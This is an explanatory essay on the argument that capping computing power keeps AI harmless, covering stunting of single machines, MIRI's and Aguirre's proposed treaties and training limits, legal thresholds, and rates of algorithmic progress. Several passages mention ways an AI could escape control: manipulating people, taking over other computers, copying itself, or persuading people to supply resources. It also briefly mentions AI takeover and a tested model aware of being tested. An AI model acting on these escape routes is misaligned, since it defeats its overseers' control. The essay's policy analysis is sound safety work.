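# "Just limit the AI's compute": the objection to AI risk and the replies to it

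## What the objection says, and the usual replies

Some AI researchers warn that future AI systems could act against human interests and resist correction. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A common response is that people can keep any AI harmless by limiting its hardware, since a program needs chips, memory and electricity, and people control all three. The science writer Brian Clegg made a closely related point in a review of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* (2014) quote Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected the simple option of pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station.

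The objection comes in two forms, and people often switch between them without noticing. It may mean restricting the machine that runs one particular AI, which the machine's owner can do without asking anybody. It may also mean restricting the computing power that anyone can use to build AI, which takes laws and probably treaties. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes restrictions of this second kind, with global limits on training and running models.

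### Compute and what developers spend it on

In AI, "compute" means computing power. *What makes compute usage regulation promising for AI governance?*, an introductory answer on the AI risk site AISafety.info, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a 2024 summary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

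The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Compute governance literature review* notes that people sometimes use "compute" to mean a total number of operations and sometimes a speed, and that the two are easy to confuse. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed at which a machine works through it is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, manages about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, according to Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would need about 38,000 years to perform that many.

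Developers use compute in different ways, and a limit on one use does not necessarily restrict the others. Training compute is the total used to produce one model by adjusting its internal numbers against a large body of data. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time somebody runs it. A model that took a warehouse of chips to train may run on hardware that fits on a desk. Research compute is what a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers.

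Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting AI development, points out that developers can use a gain in efficiency to build the same AI with less compute or a better AI with the same compute. For example, in July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that his two-and-a-half-year-old laptop could now write the game Space Invaders in JavaScript, using a newly released model. The laptop was no faster than when it was new, so the improvement came from the models.

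### Efficiency, competition and enforcement

The usual replies to the objection fall under these headings.

On efficiency, AISafety.info's *What are the limitations of compute governance?* warns that progress in hardware and algorithms will let smaller and smaller training runs produce powerful models. It adds that some dangerous uses of AI need little compute to begin with. A person can adapt an existing model, build software around it that extends what it can do, or simply run it, all for much less than the original training cost. The LessWrong post *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* grants the premise of the objection, that a ceiling on compute sets a rough ceiling on intelligence, and still expects the ceiling to become harder to enforce day by day as methods and chips improve. (LessWrong is a web forum where much of this debate takes place.)

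The competition reply is that developers have rivals. *Superintelligence 13* observes that if one developer holds its AI back, somebody less careful can overtake it with an unrestrained AI. It concludes that limiting a system is like slowing down research, which gains time but is not a solution in itself. A political scientist who joined the discussion objected to how often the other participants wrote "we", because politics always includes a "them". Even within one country, the political scientist added, rival security agencies keep secrets from each other and compete for funds.

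The most practical complaint is that limits on compute are hard to enforce. AISafety.info compares them with controls on nuclear material, which determined people can get around. If new techniques allow developers to spread a training run over many sites, inspectors can no longer rely on watching the large data centres. Strict rules may also backfire in the long run by giving those shut out a reason to build a separate chip supply chain or put more effort into better algorithms.

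Efficiency gains and the difficulty of enforcement are mainly problems for limits meant to apply to everyone. Competition also undermines limits on a single machine, because one owner's restraint doesn't limit anyone else's machines.

### Limiting a single machine

In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, Cogliati (2025) claims that limiting a computer to 64 KiB of total storage is "definitely sufficient" to prevent an AGI that gains independence from people, whatever program the computer runs, and that 2 MiB is very likely sufficient. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB; the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, had 64 KiB of memory.) Cogliati calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations.

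The argument starts with ways an AI could escape control. It could manipulate people, which probably requires fluent language; manipulate its physical surroundings, which requires some ability to simulate them; or take over other computers. Cogliati then checks whether language and simulation would fit in 64 KiB of memory, or 65,536 bytes. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, so even half of a typical 20,000-word vocabulary doesn't fit unless the program compresses it. For simulation, a cube of material ten units on a side has 1,000 units. If each unit needs nine four-byte numbers, and the program stores a state before and a state after, the total is 72,000 bytes, which is also over the limit.

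The argument is weaker for larger machines. Language software commonly represents each word by a list of a hundred or more numbers. At one byte per number, 512 KiB holds about 5,000 words, which is still too few for fluency. A 2 MiB machine could hold about 20,000 words, a full human vocabulary, but would have no space left for a program to use them. At that size the arithmetic no longer rules out language by a wide margin, which fits the step down from "definitely" to "very likely".

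Neither test covers taking over other computers. Viruses have done that for decades, and a virus can be tiny. Cogliati accepts this, and also that enough Commodore 64s wired together might be dangerous. The estimate therefore holds for a standalone machine with no network and no disk drive that the program can freely write to.

It also holds for a machine that couldn't run a useful modern AI. Cogliati puts the memory of state-of-the-art systems at 1 GiB or much more, which is at least 512 times the 2 MiB limit and more than 16,000 times the 64 KiB one. Cogliati considers any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly able to run a superhuman AGI, based on a rough estimate that 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to emulate a human brain. The "almost certainly dangerous" computer is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the "almost certainly safe" one. Nobody can say where in that range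 computers become dangerous, because there is no worked-out theory for them like the one nuclear engineers have for how much uranium they can safely bring together.

Some estimates put the limit uncomfortably low. Byrnes treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of a single gaming card, as a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run, rather than train, a human-level AGI. A reader replied that the card reaches its top speed only on dense, regular grids of numbers, whereas the brain's signalling is sparse, so imitating a brain on such a card would take far more compute than the comparison implies. This reply is fair and leaves the figure very uncertain. The requirements are clearer for systems well short of AGI. According to *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, most current personal computers can run a language model that more or less passes a Turing test, in which a machine tries to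 pass for a human in conversation. An owner who wants a wide safety margin would have to limit the AI to less compute than an ordinary home computer has.

Bostrom had discussed this kind of measure in *Superintelligence*, calling it "stunting". The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes stunting as running an AI on slow hardware, cutting its memory or restricting the data it can process. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because too much stunting would leave just another piece of dumb software, while too little might let the system overcome its handicap. Restricting data is also difficult because a clever system may be able to infer a good deal about everything else from facts that look narrow, such as those about peptide chemistry.

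Participants in the LessWrong reading group looked for a way out of the dilemma. One proposed limiting an AI skill by skill, with a list of forbidden subjects that included structured programming languages. Another replied that a grasp of structure is probably part of general intelligence, so a system could not have general intelligence without it. The organiser is more hopeful in the notes to *Superintelligence 13*, writing that a limited AI might still be nearly as useful as an unlimited one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

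Everyday experience supports part of that hope. Willison's laptop is a capped machine, and the model on it does useful work and threatens nobody. Some systems are clearly both useful and harmless, and Bostrom's dilemma matters most for people who want work that only a very capable AI can do. But no owner knows how much compute a system can have before it becomes dangerous, and that amount changes as methods improve. A capable system may also seek more resources than its owner gave it, by copying itself to other machines or persuading people to supply them. The single-machine form of the objection therefore fails as a general answer to AI risk, because it is convincing only for computers far too small for modern AI and puts no limit on other computers. To have any force, the objection must rely on limits that apply to everyone.

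### Could a limit make things worse?

Two LessWrong posts argue that hardware limits could add to the danger. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, apparently also by Cogliati, compares the least hardware that can run any AGI with the least that can run an ethical one, meaning an AGI that can correctly choose actions that harm no one. Since an ethical AGI is also an AGI, the second minimum cannot be lower than the first. It is probably higher, because deleting the part of the smallest possible ethical AGI that works out which atoms other beings are using would leave a smaller program that takes whatever atoms it can. A legal limit between the two levels would permit dangerous AGIs and rule out every ethical one.

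The logic is sound, but it covers only the odds of surviving an AGI once somebody has built one. A limit also changes the odds that anybody builds one. Suppose, as the author does for illustration, that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an AGI built under a loose limit and no chance under a tighter limit, inside the gap. The tighter limit is then worse only if it reduces the probability of an AGI by less than a tenth. The author concedes that more compute very likely makes an AGI more likely, so a limit that substantially restricts compute should reduce the probability by more than that. One reader went further and called the odds of surviving a randomly built AGI infinitesimal, in which case the gap makes practically no difference.

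Another reader, in the fuller discussion of the post, pointed out that an ethical AGI should need less hardware as researchers learn more about how AI models work internally. A ban might then be worth having for the time it gains. The author replied that the minimum in question is a physical constant, the lowest that any technology could ever achieve. That saves the definition but weakens the argument, since what people can build under a limit depends on what they know at the time. Deleting a component also shows only that the gap exists, and if the gap is narrow, few limits will fall within it.

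*Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* argues instead that limiting compute could make AI more dangerous, though its author calls it "rather controversial and not very well researched". On this view, intelligence is largely the ability to form abstractions, which are compressed models of the world. Good abstractions are hard to find, so a creature or company with room to grow will add more patterns of the kind it already has, and only one that has run out of room will look for better ones. Humans, on this account, learned to think abstractly because the size of their hips kept their heads from growing much. The author fears that a hard ceiling on compute would likewise push AI developers towards systems that invent rules, whereas present systems interpolate between known cases.

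The story about brains proves little. Every animal has a limited skull, and nearly all of them have never developed abstract thought, so tight limits are not enough to produce it. SB 1047, the author's example of an absolute constraint, would have imposed duties on developers of large models without forbidding anyone to train them. Compute is also already expensive, so developers have a reason to look for better methods even without a law. A more modest worry remains, which AISafety.info shares: strict limits could shift effort towards more powerful algorithms. The size of that shift depends on how developers find better algorithms and whether the search itself takes a lot of compute.

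### A remedy is not an all-clear

People can bring up limits on compute for nearly opposite reasons. The newcomer cites the possibility of limits as a reason not to worry. The If Anyone Builds It site calls for limits on chips on the grounds that catastrophe is likely without them. It also calls for a ban on AI research, because AI will probably not always need enormous amounts of computing power. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects both positions. In a 2023 remark that Willison reproduced, he wrote that the technology itself needs no regulation and that capping compute is as pointless as setting a legal maximum on the size of databases.

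Only the newcomer's version is an objection to AI risk, and it is missing a premise. Even if AI will not become dangerous as long as everyone keeps to a strict enough limit, the objection still has to show that everyone will keep to one, and warnings about AI are largely warnings that they may not. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds the case for restraint quite strong in an idealised world, and says the hard questions are whether real forms of restraint are feasible and desirable. Vaccines made measles avoidable, but it still kills unvaccinated children. Likewise, a workable limit on compute would show that the danger from AI is avoidable, not that there is none, and it would protect people only if someone put it in place.

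## The case that limits on computing power can work

People who fear AI have drawn up detailed plans to limit compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares to nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

Advocates think such limits could work because of how developers currently build AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run massive computations on neural networks. Because these computations are so difficult and expensive, not doing them is, in a sense, easy. Governments would still need to make sure that nobody does them, and they could use the hardware to do that.

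### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full paper behind GovAI's summary. They find that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure, and that it comes from very few suppliers.

Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips introduced in 2022 that people now use as a unit of computing capacity. By the paper's calculation, such a machine would draw more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling. Some data centres may be underground, though, and finding a building doesn't show which AI is running inside it.

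Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it from the network. Nobody can block access to a published algorithm this way, because anyone who has downloaded it can easily copy it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption method RSA.

Inspectors can also count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. They can use these figures to work out whether a cluster could carry out a training run of a given size. Human talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers.

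Finally, a government that wants to control the supply of AI chips has few companies to deal with. Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that lost access to them could not quickly build its own.

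Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments should act before a model exists. Running a single copy of a finished model takes relatively little compute, and someone can steal the model or its owner can post it online. Regulators would then have little hope of finding every copy. The paper shows that compute is the easiest input to limit, but it does not call for a cap or say how strict a limit should be. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

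### Limits on training, chips and research

Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on training an AI and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running it. The speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working together. A machine running at that speed would reach the training limit in just under four months.

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* explain how to count the computation used to make a model. The total includes preparing the model's data and any later fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt it. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts as well, so developers could not get around the limit by using a giant model to train a small one. Trial models that people examine and discard do not count, so developers could run as many experiments as they liked, provided each stayed under the limit.

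In Aguirre's example, the US government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep running. The chips could shut themselves down when permission expires, using security features like those that let an owner disable a stolen phone. The United States, China and other chip-making countries then set up an international agency to oversee the limits.

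Aguirre intends this cap mainly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. His essay Keep the Future Human concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause acute harm unless the limit is quite low. For AGI, the essay relies mainly on legal liability and safety licensing.

MIRI's treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

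Companies have already trained models above this limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, but developers would need a special exemption to train new ones of that size. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

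The draft also limits how many chips anyone may hold without monitoring. Any linked set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to such facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A group that stayed within the chip limit would therefore need at least that long to reach the training limit in secret, which the draft treats as too slow to be practical.

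Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest an even lower number. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's companion site, proposes a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so a needlessly low limit would hamper only a few people, whereas they think one set too high could kill everyone. The site's draft treaty nevertheless sets the limit at 16, which a note to its *Article II* describes as likely still safe for some time.

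Aguirre's training limit and MIRI's differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They choose a low figure because stopping too late would be much harder to enforce. Once an AI exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the running of AI as well as the training, which takes far more intrusive measures.

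A newer proposal would limit how AI companies use the compute they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share used for capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027. Capabilities research here covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI systems to help with either. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes up 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes up 19 percent.

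Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish each category's share for an independent auditor to check. On the proposal's site, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that every two weeks the company also describe perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects from the second category. This would make it harder to disguise capabilities research as other work.

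Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place, such as MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. One weakness is that a percentage cap allows more research compute as the company grows. A developer that cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute would return to its old level of research compute once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold.

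This cap has the advantage of covering experiments that Aguirre's does not. If developers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, limiting research compute should also slow the efficiency gains that undermine other caps.

### Legal thresholds are not caps

Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer who uses more than a set amount of compute to train a model takes on extra duties but may continue training. People sometimes cite these laws as if they already capped compute.

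The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that, under the AI Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, the developer must then test the model, assess and reduce any risks on a European scale, and report serious incidents.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the law extends whistleblower protections.

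| Training compute | Source of the rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training runs |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Extra duties |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Keep the Future Human | Ban on training |

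Both laws apply only to training runs of a size that MIRI's treaty would normally forbid. They give governments some practice in measuring training runs, but they do not show that a government can stop one.

### A ceiling that comes down

Advocates of caps know that algorithms are improving, and their plans usually allow for it. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and for governments to lower it as training methods became more efficient. Aguirre's international agency could lower its limits for the same reason. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

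Somebody also has to decide how far to lower the ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and adjust the ceiling when a model matches earlier models' performance with less compute. It calls for a substantial safety margin because tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. The margin would also have to cover delay, since the panel would learn of an improvement only after somebody had trained a model with it.

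The bigger problem is that a limit that keeps falling will eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, one year of progress would allow a training run at their 10²⁴ FLOP limit to match DeepSeek-V3. To keep pace, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and about a fifth of one chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

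### Banning research as well

This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research too. The treaty's Article VIII covers methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. It does not cover narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Developers could use only techniques from an approved list in any training run above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would have a chance to notice forbidden research.

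Compute requirements can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make a carefully chosen ceiling far too high with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need much less compute from the start.

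*Why a research ban?*, on the book's site, defends the ban. It admits that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but predicts that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. The percentage is a guess, but the point about corporations is stronger, because a large company would struggle to hide an illegal research programme from its staff.

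The advocates of this ban, who also propose some of the strictest hardware limits, agree with much of the efficiency reply. By asking for the ban, they concede that a cap on hardware alone cannot keep AI harmless indefinitely. Scher and colleagues write that if governments limit only compute or only algorithms, AI will keep improving through the other.

The ban also makes their plan harder to carry out. The case for controlling chips was that they are much easier to control than ideas. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to detect and hard to keep people from using, so a plan that depends on restricting algorithms loses part of that advantage.

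Caps could still delay dangerous AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks a large coalition of countries could enforce limits that grew stricter as algorithms improved. In his view, its members could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer. He doubts such a pause could last for decades, because restrictions on algorithms are hard to verify, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

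## Whether better algorithms defeat a cap

A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, at a rate set by g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. At g = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. After t years, a cap of C therefore permits models that would take C × gᵗ to train today. To hold the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to C / gᵗ by then.

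MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. If governments never lowered the cap, developers could legally match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today once the compute required had fallen a hundredfold. That would take about 4.2 years if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years at a factor of 6, and 1.1 years at a factor of 60. Researchers have published estimates at all three rates.

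### How fast the compute requirement falls

The figure of 3 is a historical average. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's treaty assumes the same rate.

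*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study with some of the same researchers, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. It measures what finished models can do. Any single test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, so the study combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. Finished models have had further training after pretraining, so this method picks up improvements that the historical study left out.

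Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's treaty, arrived at much higher figures in December 2025. Scher took a series of capability levels and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so neither figure is precise. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a result between twofold and 200-fold.

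Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looked efficient beside them. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still considers the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and partly because newer models do more of their computing when they run. But Shah thinks 3 is too low, and predicted that the compute needed for one level of performance would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year.

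| Estimate | What it covers | g | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capabilities of finished models | 6 | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60 | 1.1 |

Scher's figures describe catching up, which is easier than going first. Once one developer has built a capable model, others know it can be done, and they can train smaller models on its output. Under a cap that everyone obeyed, nobody would build larger models to learn from, though existing ones would still help for a while. The higher rates therefore fit the first year or two of a cap, or a cap that some developers ignore. For a cap that had held for several years, rates closer to the lower ones seem more plausible, unless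 AI systems themselves speed up the research.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

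backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes training after the pretraining stage, and calls it really bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

The disclosure is a serious problem for the looser caps. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every model trained with less than 10²⁶, with at least a tenfold margin. Such models also fall below the threshold in SB 53, and Anthropic has recommended since June that the law's threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵. MIRI's stricter plan is less affected. It would let people hold 16 H100s without monitoring, and those would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, or 20 years to perform 10²⁵.

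Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published an article on the same day. The fullest account of it is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese). Kaplan expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. A company can thus train a model with little compute after using far more to learn how, and a cap on individual runs doesn't limit that earlier use.

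### Limiting what training achieves

Governments or companies could instead limit the result of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests limiting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Developers would agree not to go below a set loss until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Training a model below that loss would break the agreement however little compute it took, so more efficient algorithms could not weaken the limit.

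OpenAI might soon reach the loss at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test data. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months.

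That does not mean g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute. The size of the break also depends on how one draws the trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report from Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten times and adds that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the jump is a small example of an overhang, the build-up of unused methods and hardware that critics of caps worry about.

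A bigger weakness of limits on loss is that they ignore reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

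A third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score of only 137. A limit set between those two losses would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

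Developers could also cheat by raising a model's pretraining loss. This need not do much harm to their products, since customers do not pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. Even honest companies would need a common way to measure loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per piece look lower.

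Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the best-behaved of the four was also the one most aware that it was being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

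Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as a first step, because it would slow AI down somewhat and companies could improve the limit later. But they think reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms and hold them in reserve. Somebody could steal these algorithms, or a company that abandoned the agreement could use them all at once. A cap on training compute has the same problem, unless it also slows the discoveries.

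### Whether a cap slows the search for algorithms

The calculations so far treat g as fixed. A cap would last longer than the formula suggests if limiting compute also lowered g.

Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed even under severe caps, such as eight H100 chips or the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This helps explain why MIRI wants a ban on some research as well as limits on chips.

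The count probably makes caps look weaker than they are. Half of the improvements need not account for half of the benefit, and some of those still possible under a cap may have been worth pursuing only because somebody had the compute to use them in a large model. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute had no reason to use it sparingly, and under a cap they might have made some of the other discoveries with less.

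In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues give a better reason to think that caps slow algorithmic progress. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small training runs, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from improvements that help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. The main one was the move to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grew with the size of the run. Algorithms for small models had therefore improved much less than 22,000-fold over the period.

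If that pattern continues, part of g depends on training runs getting bigger, and a cap removes that part. How much it removes is disputed. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is small when compute merely stops growing. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3. To measure the gain without extra compute, it should test the new algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain is 2.5.

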